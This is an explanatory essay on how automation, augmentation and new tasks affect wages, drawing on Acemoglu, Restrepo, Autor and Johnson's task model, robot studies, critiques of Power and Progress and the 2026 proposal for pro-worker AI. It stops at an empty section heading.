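# Augmentation versus automation and the case for pro-worker AI

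## Automation, new tasks and wages before generative AI

Pro-worker AI is artificial intelligence that makes workers' skills and expertise more valuable. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argue that AI could do this on a large scale, but that markets and the AI industry favor replacing workers, and that public policy should correct the imbalance. Their argument draws on a distinction that labor economists developed before generative AI, which produces text, images and code, came into wide use. Automation is technology that lets machines or software take over tasks people used to do. Augmentation is a looser, everyday term for technology that helps people work. It covers both a tool that speeds up an electrician and an invention that creates a new trade, though the two can have quite different effects on wages.

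### The task model

A task is a unit of work that goes into making a product or service, whether a person or a machine does it. Making a shirt takes design, spinning, weaving and dyeing, but also accounting, transport and sales. Older economic models don't distinguish between tasks. In them, output comes from labor and capital (machines, buildings, software), and new technology makes one or the other more productive at everything.

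In a 2003 paper on computers, Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane focused on tasks. Their main point, which Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson restate in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026), is that conventional computers suit routine tasks because they follow explicit rules quickly and accurately. A programmer can reduce such tasks to the same fixed steps in a stable setting. People kept doing the work that called for judgment or improvisation. This helps explain why production and clerical jobs, which are in the middle of the pay scale, declined in most rich countries.

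Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, then at Boston University, turned the idea into a general model in 2018. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) presents a version in which all tasks lie on a line from *N* − 1 to *N*, in increasing order of people's advantage over machines. Firms use machines for every task up to a threshold *I* and people for every task above it. Automation raises *I*. Creating new tasks, which people do better than machines at least at first, raises *N*. The line's length is fixed, so the oldest tasks drop off the bottom as new ones arrive at the top.

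The labor share is the part of the value produced that goes to workers, the rest going to owners of capital. In the model it equals

*s* = 1 / [1 + ((1 − Γ) / Γ) × ((*R* / *A*ₖ) / (*W* / *A*ₗ))^(1 − σ)]

Here Γ is roughly the share of tasks that people do, *W* is the wage, *R* is the rental price of capital, and *A*ₗ and *A*ₖ are the productivity of labor and capital. The elasticity σ measures how readily production shifts toward tasks that have become cheaper. If σ is 1, the labor share doesn't depend on prices and equals the share of tasks that people do, *N* − *I*. Estimates of σ are a little below 1, so prices affect the labor share only slightly.

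Automation has two opposing effects on the demand for labor. The displacement effect lowers demand because machines take over tasks that people did. The productivity effect raises it because firms automate to cut costs, cheaper production raises output, and higher output requires more labor in the tasks people still do. The labor share always falls in the industry that automates, but total pay can rise or fall. New tasks for people also raise productivity, but they add to the demand for labor instead of displacing it, which is called the reinstatement effect. *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation* (National Bureau of Economic Research, 2019) gives the example of the internet, which probably reduced the need for corporate librarians but created work for web designers and search engine optimizers.

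Labor-augmenting technology makes workers faster or better at tasks they already do, without changing how tasks are divided between workers and machines. In the model it therefore hardly changes the labor share, and for realistic values of σ it raises the demand for labor.

### A worked example

In an economy with 100 equally weighted tasks, of which people do 60, labor gets 60 percent of output if σ equals 1. If machines take over 10 of those 60 tasks, labor's share falls to 50 percent.

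Total pay is output multiplied by the labor share. If automation cuts that share from 60 to 50 percent and the number of workers stays the same, output must grow by 20 percent to keep the average wage from falling. With output starting at 100, workers first get 60, which is half of 120. If the machines are barely better than the people they replace and output rises by 5 percent, workers get half of 105, or 52.5, and the average wage falls by 12.5 percent. If output rises by 30 percent, they get 65 and the average wage rises by about 8 percent.

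If 10 new tasks for people then replace 10 of the tasks that machines do, people again do 60 tasks in 100 and the labor share returns to 60 percent. Even with the poor machines, which raise output by only 5 percent, workers now get 63, or 5 percent more than at the start, not counting any output the new tasks add.

Acemoglu and Restrepo call the 5 percent case a "so-so" technology. So-so automation displaces workers but raises productivity little, and in their model it is more likely to lower wages than brilliant automation is. The gain from automating a task depends on how much it reduces costs, and the reduction is small where workers were already cheap or good at the task and the machine is only slightly better. Acemoglu's examples are supermarket self-checkout, where the customer does the cashier's work, and automated telephone menus (Dizikes 2020, *Study finds stronger links between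 automation and inequality*). The effect of a given machine therefore also depends on where firms install it. In Germany, Japan and South Korea, where aging has made production workers scarce, robots replace expensive labor, so the productivity effect should be larger.

The example's result depends on taking the growth of output as given. Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Unpacking Skill Bias* (2020) instead assumes that firms can get as much capital as they want at a constant cost, and its online appendix proves that any technology that raises productivity then also raises the average wage. Under this assumption, firms in the example would keep adding machines until output had grown by more than 20 percent. Automation can still cut the pay of the group whose tasks it takes, while other workers gain. The claim that automation can make particular workers poorer is therefore more robust than the claim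 that it can lower the average wage, which requires capital to be slow or costly to expand.

The task model also explains facts that the earlier model could not. In the earlier model, technology raised the productivity of college-educated workers faster than that of others. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate that for this to explain the growth of the college pay premium between 1963 and 1987, college workers' productivity would have had to grow by 11.3 percent a year. That alone would have raised productivity across the economy by at least 1.9 percent a year, but it actually grew by 1.2 percent. Pay for workers without a college education should also have risen, but real wages for men without college peaked in 1970 and then fell by about 0.2 percent a year. In the task model, automation that cuts the cost of a task by 30 percent could produce the same rise in the premium with productivity growth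 of only 0.54 percent a year.

### The US record, 1947 to 2017

No statistical agency counts tasks, so Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred changes in them from labor shares in the 2019 paper. For each of several dozen US industries, they took the change in the labor share, subtracted the part that changes in wages and capital costs would explain with σ set at 0.8, and attributed the remainder to changes in tasks. They counted a negative remainder over a five-year window as displacement and a positive one as reinstatement. This assumes that no industry both automates and creates new tasks within the same five years. If an industry does both, the two effects offset each other and the method understates each.

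| Percent per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of total pay per head of population | 2.5 | 1.33 |
| Productivity effect | 2.4 | 1.54 |
| Displacement effect | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47 | +0.35 |

Before 1987, new tasks for workers (reinstatement) offset the tasks lost to automation (displacement), and pay grew with productivity. After 1987, displacement ran at twice the rate of reinstatement, and after 2000 pay per head hardly grew. In manufacturing, displacement reduced the demand for labor by about 30 percent after 1987.

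In the table, slower productivity growth accounts for most of the slowdown in pay growth, a point that popular accounts of this work tend to miss. Growth in pay per head slowed by 1.17 percentage points, of which 0.86 came from slower productivity growth and about 0.34 from the change in tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo reply that the two are connected, because new tasks raise productivity and so-so automation adds little to it. That is plausible, but the decomposition does not test it.

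*Unpacking Skill Bias* has a second set of figures from the same method, for 44 industries. In the average industry between 1947 and 1987, displacement reduced the labor share by 17 percent and reinstatement raised it by 19.6 percent. Between 1987 and 2016, displacement reduced it by 16 percent and reinstatement raised it by 10 percent. These are changes in labor's share of an industry's value added, though Dizikes, writing for MIT's news office, mistakenly described them as percentages of jobs. Displacement sped up in the later period, from 0.425 to 0.55 percent a year. Its total was slightly smaller because the period was eleven years shorter.

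The method cannot identify the cause of the remainder. If firms gain the power to raise prices further above their costs, the labor share falls even without new machines. The same can happen if employers face less competition for workers and can pay them less than the value of what they produce. Acemoglu and Restrepo accept that either change would distort their estimates, and they left the problem to later work. Offshoring also looks like automation in these data, because tasks leave domestic workers in both cases.

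They checked the estimates against other evidence. Labor lost more ground in industries with more robots, more routine jobs in 1990, or wider use of computer-controlled machinery. It did better in industries with many new job titles. These relationships held after controlling for Chinese imports and offshoring. So automation is very probably part of the remainder, though how large a part is still an open question. There is little doubt that the labor share itself has fallen. Acemoglu and colleagues report a decline over the past two decades in the United States and many other countries.

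It is also unclear why automation outpaced the creation of new tasks, and this question matters more for policy. Computers may have made automation easier while good ideas for new tasks ran short. Or firms may have had the same range of options as before but chosen differently, because the tax code subsidizes equipment and taxes employment, and because large technology companies built their businesses around small workforces. Policy would have much less to correct under the first explanation. Acemoglu and Restrepo find the second more plausible, but say they have no complete answer.

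### Counting new work

In those estimates, reinstatement is any increase in the labor share that has no other known cause. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) looked for new work directly. People describe their jobs in their own words in the US census, and Census Bureau staff match each answer to an index of roughly 35,000 job titles. When a title that matches nothing in the index keeps appearing, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. Autor and colleagues compared editions of the index from 1930 to 2018 and excluded rewordings of existing titles. For instance, "software applications developer" did not count as new because "software developer" was already there. "Airplane designer" entered the index in 1950, "mental-health counselor" in 1970, and "wind turbine technician" and "sommelier" in 2010.

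Autor and colleagues estimate that about six in ten American workers in 2018 were in job specialties that the index did not contain in 1940. The figure was 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent among production workers. These figures are approximate because the Census Bureau does not publish how many people hold each title. If 30 percent of the titles in an occupation were new, Autor and colleagues assigned 30 percent of its workers to new work. They tested this method against the full 1940 census and found that the number of people in new titles rose with the share of new titles, but less than one for one. A new title can also mean that enough people have begun to specialize in an existing activity, as happened with serving wine by 2010.

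From 1940 to 1980, new work was spread across the pay scale much as existing work was, with plenty in factories and offices. After 1980, less of it appeared in construction, transport, production and clerical jobs. For college graduates, new professional occupations fully offset that loss. For workers without a degree, most of the replacement work was in low-paid personal and health services. The middle of the labor market therefore shrank both because old jobs disappeared and because fewer new ones were created.

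Autor and colleagues then used the text of US patents issued since 1920 to study where new work comes from. They classed a patent as automation if its wording resembled descriptions of the tasks workers perform, and as augmentation if it resembled the titles in the census index, which describe what an occupation provides. A patent could fall into both categories or neither. For example, a 1976 patent for automatic mail processing counted as automation because it matched the work of mail handlers, while a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails counted as augmentation because it matched an occupation that includes nail technicians.

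New job titles appeared where augmentation patents were common, and automation patents did not predict them. Employment and total pay grew in occupations exposed to augmentation and shrank in those exposed to automation. Because innovation may follow employment, the analysis was repeated using only the patenting that flowed from breakthroughs two decades earlier, and the result held. Automation also appeared to erode labor demand more strongly after 1980, while the effect of augmentation did not strengthen, though the paper cautions that its measures are too coarse to settle this. Acemoglu and Restrepo found a similar pattern in entirely different data. Trade and demographics also affected new work. Import competition from China slowed the arrival of new titles in the occupations it hit, and changes in the age of the population sped it up in others, particularly in personal services.

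Industries with more reinstatement shifted their demand toward workers without college before 1987 and toward graduates afterward. Displacement favored graduates in both periods, and after 1987 displacement accounts for about 30 percent of the differences between industries in how far demand moved toward them. In companion work on wage inequality published in 2022, Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed most of the change in the US wage structure to changes in how tasks were divided among groups of workers and machines.

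### The dispute over robots

Industrial robots offer a more direct test, because they are a clear case of automation and an industry body counts them. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) compared US commuting zones, which are local labor markets. They had robot numbers by industry but not by place, so they estimated each zone's exposure from its mix of industries before robots spread. A zone with many car plants, for example, had high exposure. They relied on the growth of robot use in European countries that had adopted robots earlier, to avoid mistaking problems specific to US industries for the effect of robots.

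Between 1990 and 2007, a zone with average exposure to robots lost 0.39 percentage points of its employment rate and 0.77 percent of its wages compared with a zone with no exposure, or about six jobs per robot. Some of the benefits went to other zones through cheaper goods and higher profits. When a model is used to account for these benefits, the estimated national loss is 0.2 percentage points of employment and 0.42 percent of wages, or 3.3 workers per robot. This estimate depends on the model being right. The national loss is modest because the United States added only about one robot per thousand workers in the period.

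Many studies of individual firms seem to contradict this, because firms that buy robots tend to hire. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) found the same pattern in France. Of 55,390 French manufacturing firms, 598 bought robots between 2010 and 2015. These firms were large and accounted for a fifth of the sector's employment. Hours worked rose by 10.9 percent in the adopting firms relative to others, while their labor share fell by 4.3 percentage points.

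Firms that adopted robots cut their costs and took business from rivals, which then shed workers. A firm's employment was 2.5 percent lower where robot adoption among its competitors was 10 percentage points higher. Adopters' job gains raised industry employment by 0.7 percent, but rivals' losses lowered it by 3.9 percent, a net fall of 3.2 percent. This total excludes any jobs that cheaper goods created in other industries.

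Another reason to distrust the simple comparison is that a firm whose orders are growing may buy robots and hire people at the same time. Gancia and co-authors (2023) found that surges in demand led to both in French data for 1994 to 2013. To isolate the effect of automation, they used exposure to it that came from outside causes, and found that this exposure led to job losses.

Lost business among rivals can reconcile firm studies with market studies only if the market studies find job losses, and some do not. Across German regions, Dauth and colleagues found that robots reduced employment in manufacturing but not overall. Graetz and Michaels compared industries in several countries and found higher productivity and wages, with job losses only among low-skilled workers. According to a 2023 summary by ITIF, a technology policy think tank, Chung and Lee studied the United States from 2005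 to 2016 and found early job losses that later reversed, with each robot eventually adding 13 to 16 jobs. Regions and industries already include many of the rivals that lose business, so something else must explain these results. It could be a productivity effect that grows over time or, in Germany, labor scarcity.

It also doesn't explain the firm studies that find the opposite of the usual pattern. The literature review in *Automation, Firm Size and Skill Groups* lists several that link automation to lower employment, including work by Bessen and colleagues. Restrepo (2024) concluded in *Automation*, his survey of the field, that displacement effects have wide qualitative support. The support is qualitative in that the studies agree far more on the existence of displacement than on whether the productivity effect outweighs it.

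## Power and Progress (2023) and the replies to it

The task model explains how automation and new tasks affect wages, but not who decides which of the two gets developed. Acemoglu and Johnson address that question in *Power and Progress* (2023), a history of technology over the past thousand years that ends with AI. They argue against what they call the productivity bandwagon, the idea that new technology, including automation, raises productivity, which then raises wages and spreads prosperity. In *Rebalancing AI* (2023), they write that such optimism is at odds with history.

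The bandwagon can fail because firms hire according to what one more worker would add, and average output per worker is a poor guide to that. A machine that lets ten people run a factory that used to need fifty raises average output per worker fivefold, but an eleventh worker may have nothing useful to do. In medieval Britain, one of the book's early examples, farming became more productive and the surplus paid for cathedrals, but peasants were no richer in 1300 than in 1100, according to MIT News' *An AI challenge only humans can solve* (2023).

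*Power and Progress* argues that wages rise when technology creates new tasks and workers have enough bargaining power to claim part of the gains. Electricity created new tasks. In passages the economist Joshua Gans quotes in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, engineers and managers reorganize factories around electric machines, which creates skilled jobs such as welding and more work for clerks and sales staff. Workers shared widely in the gains only after the Second World War, when unions were strong.

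Workers can also gain bargaining power when labor is scarce. Paul Seabright of the Toulouse School of Economics, who reviewed the book for the TLS (2023), points out that peasants' real wages in Western Europe rose substantially after the Black Death and fell again when the population recovered. Until then, labor was too scarce for elites to hold wages down.

The most contested step in the argument is that people choose the direction of technology, and that those with power make the choice. Power here includes persuasion, such as an entrepreneur's ability to sell the public a vision of the future. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that companies have directed digital technology toward automation since about 1980 and are now doing the same with AI. In *Can Massive Technological Progress Hurt Workers?*, Scott Morton (2024) summarizes the thesis as the claim that governance, rather than competition,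 determines whether society benefits. If so, more competitive markets would not be enough to fix the problem.

In *Book review*, on his blog Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith objects that Acemoglu and Johnson's idea of power is too broad to test. They write that when two people want the same loaf of bread, power determines who gets it. By that definition, whoever gains from a technology must have had power, whatever the actual cause.

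### Industrial Britain

Johnson told MIT News that British workers struggled for a hundred years to get any share of the productivity gains in textiles and railways. Machines clearly harmed some trades. The number of handloom weavers grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, then fell to 43,000 by 1850 as power looms spread. Their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805, then fell back to 75 pence by 1830. Machines also contributed much to the earlier rise, because mechanized spinning had increased the demand for weavers.

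*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) contains these figures but rejects the period as a precedent for AI. Crafts kept the wage data of Robert Allen, an economic historian who had found that workers gained little, but used newer estimates of output.

| Year | Output per worker (1770 = 100) | Real earnings (1770 = 100) | Labor share (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 61.0 |
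| 1800 | 113.8 | 109.3 | 55.8 |
| 1820 | 115.9 | 111.6 | 59.0 |
| 1840 | 143.9 | 127.1 | 59.2 |
| 1860 | 164.1 | 154.7 | 60.2 |

From 1770 to 1820, real earnings rose by about 12 percent and output per worker by about 16 percent. Workers gained little mainly because output per worker grew so slowly. Steam added 0.02 percentage points a year or less to productivity growth before 1830, and even in 1851 textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13 percent of workers. The population was also growing fast, which Crafts estimates would have cut real wages by about a quarter in earlier centuries.

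Acemoglu and Johnson themselves treat a falling labor share as the sign of automation. Crafts estimates that Britain's labor share fell in the late 18th century but recovered as factories spread. It held up even while earnings lagged behind output because it depends on wages relative to the prices of what workers produce, and British goods such as cotton cloth were getting cheaper. Allen had instead adjusted wages for the cost of living, and his estimate of the labor share fell to 44 percent by 1860. Profits grew from 17 to 31 percent of national income between 1770 and 1860, but at the expense of landowners, whose share fell from 22 to 8.5 percent.

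The weavers' experience supports the claim that machines can ruin a trade, but the national figures suggest slow growth more than a technology biased against labor. Those figures leave out working conditions. In *Live Long and Prosper*, a review of the book for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Loungani (2023) recalls the longer hours of textile workers and the children in coal mines.

British wages later grew faster than productivity. Loungani reports that wages rose by more than 120 percent between 1840 and 1900, while productivity rose by 90 percent. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute this to worker organization and the new tasks that came with inventions such as the steamship and the telegraph. New kinds of work had already been spreading. Crafts reports that families in lower-middle-class occupations rose from 8.6 to 15.4 percent of all families between 1798 and 1846.

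Smith asks how anyone knows that the telegraph created more work for operators than it took from messengers. He also asks why modern communications, which the book blames for offshoring, should have had the opposite effect. Nothing could disprove the theory if the only evidence that a technology created tasks is that wages rose.

### The United States since 1980

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) report in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* that between 1980 and 2017 the labor share in US private business outside farming fell from 63 to 56 percent, and the real wages of men with a high school diploma fell by 6 percent. In a 2023 statement to the US Senate, Acemoglu said automation was the most important cause of rising inequality, ahead of globalization and changes in labor market institutions.

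Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer reject that ranking in the Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (2024). They blame slow wage growth on deliberate policy choices that weakened workers' bargaining position, such as letting unions decline and the federal minimum wage erode, and think technology had little to do with it. They therefore think the best AI policy is to increase workers' bargaining power in general.

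Bivens and his colleague Larry Mishel noticed that in Acemoglu and Restrepo's robot research, greater exposure to information technology as a whole, unlike exposure to robots, had either no effect or a positive effect on employment and wages. This supports the critics, because *Power and Progress* blames digital technology in general, and robots are only a narrow category of it. Smith adds that US wage inequality stopped rising in the early 2010s, just as machine learning took off.

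Trade is another rival explanation. In a comment published with the tax study by Acemoglu and colleagues, the economist Eric Zwick ranked manufacturing industries by their exposure to automation. The more exposed industries lost more jobs from 2000 to 2007, but the correlation was weak. He considers the evidence on trade and offshoring quite strong.

The automation account is still supported by evidence that labor lost more in industries that adopted more robots, a link that remained after accounting for imports and offshoring. An eroding minimum wage would not easily produce that pattern, but declining unions might, since unions had also been strong in manufacturing. The data therefore don't support the claim that technology hardly mattered, but they can't establish that it was the most important cause.

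The two explanations are also in tension. If workers lose bargaining power and become cheaper, firms have less reason to replace them. Lawrence Katz, in another comment on the tax study, reasons that the decline of worker power should have reduced excessive automation. In the policy memo *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2023) observe that some managers prefer machines because machines don't join unions, which implies that strong unions can encourage automation. Unions are more likely to help if they bargain over the use of technology as well as pay. The book's example is American unions in the 1960s, which insisted on training so that their members could operate new machinery.

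### The goal of imitating people

Acemoglu and Johnson regard the pursuit of human-level AI as an ideology. Their memo with Autor calls it the "dominant intellectual paradigm" of the technology sector. Researchers and executives judge AI by whether it matches people at a task, and many aim for artificial general intelligence, which would match and then surpass the human mind. People with that goal tend to build replacements for workers even where tools for workers would be worth more. Johnson's alternative is "machine usefulness," such as AI that lets home health aides do more. In 2026 Acemoglu and colleagues still listed a "pervasive pro-automation ideology" among the reasons for underinvestment in pro-worker AI.

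*The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) raised a similar worry a year before the book. The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test, which a machine passes if its answers are indistinguishable from a person's. Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, argues that people who are indispensable to production can insist on a share of what it earns. They lose that leverage, in politics as well as at work, once machines can substitute for them. A government could redistribute the proceeds, but the recipients would depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the machines. Brynjolfsson calls this a trap because people without power would have no means of getting it back.

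Imitation also wastes potential. Brynjolfsson imagines that ancient Greek engineers had automated every job of their time, from herding sheep to making pots. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure but nothing like modern health or living standards, because most of the value created since then came from new goods and services. Imitation still tempts researchers, who know a task is possible if people already do it, and managers, who find it easier to swap a machine into an existing process than to redesign the process.

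In *The Turing Transformation*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) reply that automating one person's task can augment another person's work. Their Brookings Institution brief argues that the effect on inequality depends on whose tasks a machine takes over. If AI does the part of a job that required rare expertise, many less specialized people may be able to do the rest. Goldfarb told University of Toronto Magazine that a firm might then delegate a complex task to someone with less training. A historical example is the mechanization of spinning, after which weavers prospered at least until 1805.

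The two sides often want the same AI tools. The 2023 memo recommends AI that helps nurses and health technicians diagnose routine problems, which Agrawal and colleagues could equally describe as automating part of a doctor's job. The memo also concedes that the programming, writing and customer service tools it praises both automate and augment.

They disagree about what happens to the displaced experts. According to the memo, highly paid workers who lose their jobs compete for lower-paid ones and push down those wages, so automating professional work won't reduce inequality. The outcome probably depends on demand. If cheaper diagnosis brings in patients who used to go without care, nurses can gain while doctors lose little. If the number of patients stays the same, the nurses' new work is taken from doctors, and it may not pay well once many people can do it.

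Gans also disputes Acemoglu and Johnson's expectation that AI will mostly bring so-so automation. They wrote that AI could not perform essential tasks involving social interaction, flexibility and communication. Gans answered that AI tools had already raised some programmers' productivity by as much as half, and that firms take the trouble to reorganize around AI only when the gain is large. His argument has held up better, because AI has become far more capable since 2023. More capable AI makes a large productivity effect more likely, but it also lets firms replace a wider range of workers.

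### The remedies and the tax code

The book proposes more than a dozen measures, including breaking up large technology companies, giving people ownership of their data and taxing digital advertising. Loungani reports that its authors consider worker organization the most important. The 2023 memo is narrower and addresses the US federal government, with five recommendations:

- equal tax rates on employing workers and on owning equipment or algorithms
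- limits on workplace surveillance, and ideally more say for workers over technology
- more funding for research on AI that complements people
- a center of AI expertise within the government
- expert advice on which AI products public schools and health programs should adopt

The tax proposal has the most detailed research behind it. Acemoglu and colleagues estimated the effective US tax rate on labor at 25.5 to 33.5 percent, where the higher figure includes benefits that people lose when they work. They put the rate on equipment and software at about 20 percent in 2000, 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax reform, which let firms deduct the full cost of such purchases immediately.

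Suppose a firm pays $100 for a worker's labor, a quarter of which goes to tax, and a machine can do the same work for $99. The firm saves $1 by buying the machine, while the worker loses $75 in take-home pay and the government loses $25 in revenue. These losses are smaller if the worker finds other work or the machine is taxed. Discouraging barely profitable automation therefore costs society very little and can preserve jobs in an economy where the tax system already keeps employment too low.

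In their model, the best tax rates would be about 18 percent on labor and 27 percent on capital. Switching to them would raise employment by 4 percent and the labor share by 0.8 percentage points, though the welfare gain would equal only 0.38 percent of consumption. If such a reform is politically impossible, a tax of about 10 percent on automating tasks that people still do relatively well would raise employment by 1.1 percent.

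Zwick doubts the study's assumption that the supply of capital responds to taxes about as much as the supply of labor does. The study sets the elasticity of capital supply at 0.65, while one earlier estimate put it between 6 and 14. The more investment shrinks when taxed, the weaker the case for taxing it. Zwick also cites evidence that when temporary tax breaks led firms to buy more equipment, their total wage bills rose, and local employment held steady or grew. This evidence is not decisive, because in the study's model cheaper capital helps workers at first and can hurt them later, once firms have time to automate more tasks. But it does mean that the harm from low taxes on equipment is still mostly a prediction.

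Katz doubts that officials administering an automation tax could tell which investments displace workers, and Zwick expects firms to relabel their purchases to avoid it. Katz also cites French evidence that automation raised employment in industries facing foreign competition, where a tax on it could reduce employment. Acemoglu and Johnson concede in *Power and Progress* that automation taxes are not currently practical.

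### Whether anyone can steer innovation

Smith mainly objects that the book gives no example of a union or government pushing a company toward a more worker-friendly invention. The unions of the 1960s won training for machines that employers had already chosen. He also doubts that anyone can tell in advance whether an invention will create more tasks than it automates. AI experts predicted the end of radiology as a career, and demand for radiologists then grew. Acemoglu and Johnson cite the same episode as evidence that people and machines work better together, but it also shows that experts can badly misjudge a technology in their own field.

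Seabright explains that prediction is so hard because almost every technology complements some groups of workers and replaces others, in proportions that become clear only after it arrives. Katz gives the example of self-driving trucks, which might look like so-so automation that eliminates drivers' jobs, yet cheaper long-distance transport could open new markets and create work in local delivery. Sarewitz (2023) goes further and denies that anyone chooses technologies in the usual sense at the scale that affects wages, because they emerge from many institutions and interests, none of which controls the result.

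Acemoglu and Johnson cite energy as a precedent, since public pressure and government subsidies helped shift innovation from fossil fuels to renewable sources. This partly answers the objection by showing that outsiders can redirect an industry's research. But regulators can measure a power plant's carbon emissions, and they have no comparable measure of how a piece of software affects jobs. Acemoglu and Johnson admit that judging how digital technologies affect wages and inequality is "much harder" than judging their effect on the climate. They propose subsidizing technologies that raise the labor share, but Smith thinks it is just as difficult to forecast which technologies will do that.

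Smith would rather raise workers' share of income after the fact, through wage subsidies funded by capital taxes and through industry-wide bargaining. If inventors have some idea of how their products will affect workers, a wage subsidy also rewards them for designing products that make workers worth hiring, without officials having to predict those effects. Equal tax rates on labor and equipment work the same way. Brynjolfsson likewise prefers broad incentives to rules about specific technologies, because complements and substitutes can be hard to tell apart in practice.

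His objection therefore applies much more to subsidies for selected inventions than to tax reform. The memo tries to limit the problem by directing research money to education, health care and skilled trades, where its authors see clear uses for AI that supports workers. Its plan to vet products for schools and health programs also requires less foresight, because experts would judge tools that already exist. They would still need a workable definition of pro-worker AI. In *WTF is pro worker AI*, his response to the 2026 paper, Gans doubts that anyone has one.

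## The 2026 definition of pro-worker AI and the policies proposed

In the 2026 paper, which the Brookings Institution's Hamilton Project published in February, Acemoglu and colleagues define a technology as pro-worker if it makes "human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities." They warn that the test is demanding and that many useful technologies fail it.

Expertise here means know-how for particular tasks. It earns high pay only if some valuable activity requires it and few people have it. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent fatal collisions, but guards typically earn about $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000. Almost any able-bodied adult can learn the guard's job in one to three days, while a controller needs years of classes and thousands of hours of apprenticeship. A technology can therefore reduce the value of expertise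 by making it either unnecessary or common.

### Five types of technology

The paper sorts technologies into five types, using examples mostly from electrical work. Two of these are capital-augmenting technology, which makes machines better, cheaper or faster at what they already do, and expertise-leveling technology, which lets less expert workers do tasks that used to need experts.

| Type | Example | Value of expertise | Labor share | Pro-worker? |
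|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting | Electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Automation | Robot that installs cable | Down | Down | No |
| Task-creating | Ethernet, fiber optics | Up | Up | Yes |
| Expertise-leveling | Oximeter that reads blood oxygen without a lab | Up for newcomers, possibly down for incumbents | Up or down | Ambiguous |

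Labor-augmenting technology is rated only "ambiguous" because it can lower the price of what workers produce. An electrician with an electric cable stripper finishes more installations a day, but if the price of an installation falls by more than her output rises, she earns less. In the task model, such technology raises the demand for labor in the economy as a whole, but workers in a single trade can still lose.

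Ethernet and fiber optics gave electricians new systems to plan and maintain. But new tasks alone do not make a technology pro-worker. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, but the pay was low because people already had the necessary skills or could learn them quickly. Acemoglu and colleagues regard this as closer to "more work" than to "new work."

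### Three tools for aircraft mechanics

The United States had about 161,000 aircraft mechanics and technicians in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. The job requires vocational training and federal certification. The paper describes three hypothetical AI tools for mechanics and technicians.

The Aviation Maintenance Automator uses cameras, microphones and thermal sensors on a hard hat to guide an untrained person through inspections and repairs. Airlines might even hire more technicians, since each would get more done. But they would have no reason to pay mechanics' wages for work that takes only basic mechanical skill.

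The AMT Assistant advises trained mechanics. It analyzes their photographs, notes and diagnostic data, recommends tests and completes the regulatory paperwork. This lets mechanics handle rare and complex faults that used to be beyond them. But it also helps novices reach expert level sooner and compete with experienced mechanics for the most difficult work. The tool is therefore partly task-creating and partly expertise-leveling. If it only sped up the paperwork, it would be plain labor augmentation, and mechanics' pay would depend on how many more repairs airlines wanted.

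AMT Liftoff retrains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft, first in simulation and then with support on the job. It is the only one of the three that Acemoglu and colleagues call unequivocally pro-worker, because the space industry needs new expertise and there are almost no spacecraft technicians for the trainees to undercut. They state this as an assumption and admit that such cases are probably rare. The advantage would also fade, because within a few years the trainees would be the incumbents and a better version of the tool would bring in new competitors.

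### Expert and inexpert tasks

The Automator lowers mechanics' pay because it takes over the difficult part of their job. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) show how much it matters which tasks are automated by comparing two occupations that computers changed between 1980 and 2018. Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic, leaving accounting clerks with the problem-solving. Their real wages rose by 39 percent and their numbers fell by 32 percent. Inventory clerks lost the tracking and pricing calculations and kept the counting and stocking. Their wages fell by 13 percent and their numbers rose by 175 percent.

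Autor and Thompson explain this by treating a job as a bundle of tasks, in which each worker must be able to do all the tasks that machines don't. If machines take over the expert tasks, less trained people can enter the job, and wages fall. If machines take over the inexpert tasks, workers spend their time on the difficult ones, so fewer people qualify and those who do earn more. The same task can be expert in one job and inexpert in another. For example, proofreading is a minor task for a professor but a core skill for an editorial assistant.

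To test this, Autor and Thompson compared descriptions of the tasks in 303 US occupations from 1977 and 2018. They rated a task as expert if its description used rare words that belong to a particular field. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), they report that wages rose by 18 percent when an occupation's expertise requirements rose by one standard deviation, while employment tended to fall. There are early signs of a similar pattern with AI. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), Klein Teeselink and Carey studied job postings in 39 countries and found slightly higher wages after ChatGPT's launch in jobs where AI could do the lower-skill tasks.

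The number of accounting clerks may have fallen for a simpler reason: firms need only so much bookkeeping, however cheap it gets. Autor and Thompson exclude this possibility by assuming that when the price of an occupation's output falls, demand for it rises more than proportionally. They acknowledge in a footnote that the possibility is plausible.

The accounting clerks also don't fit the 2026 classification well. The paper lists automation as lowering the value of expertise, but the software that automated their work made the remaining clerks' expertise worth more. It also coincided with a loss of about half a million jobs. The definition is based on the value of expertise, not on how many people get to use it. Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish automation that only saves labor from automation that makes expertise less valuable. They point out that Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word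 processors but went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. However, their five categories include only one for both kinds of automation.

### Scarcity and universal education

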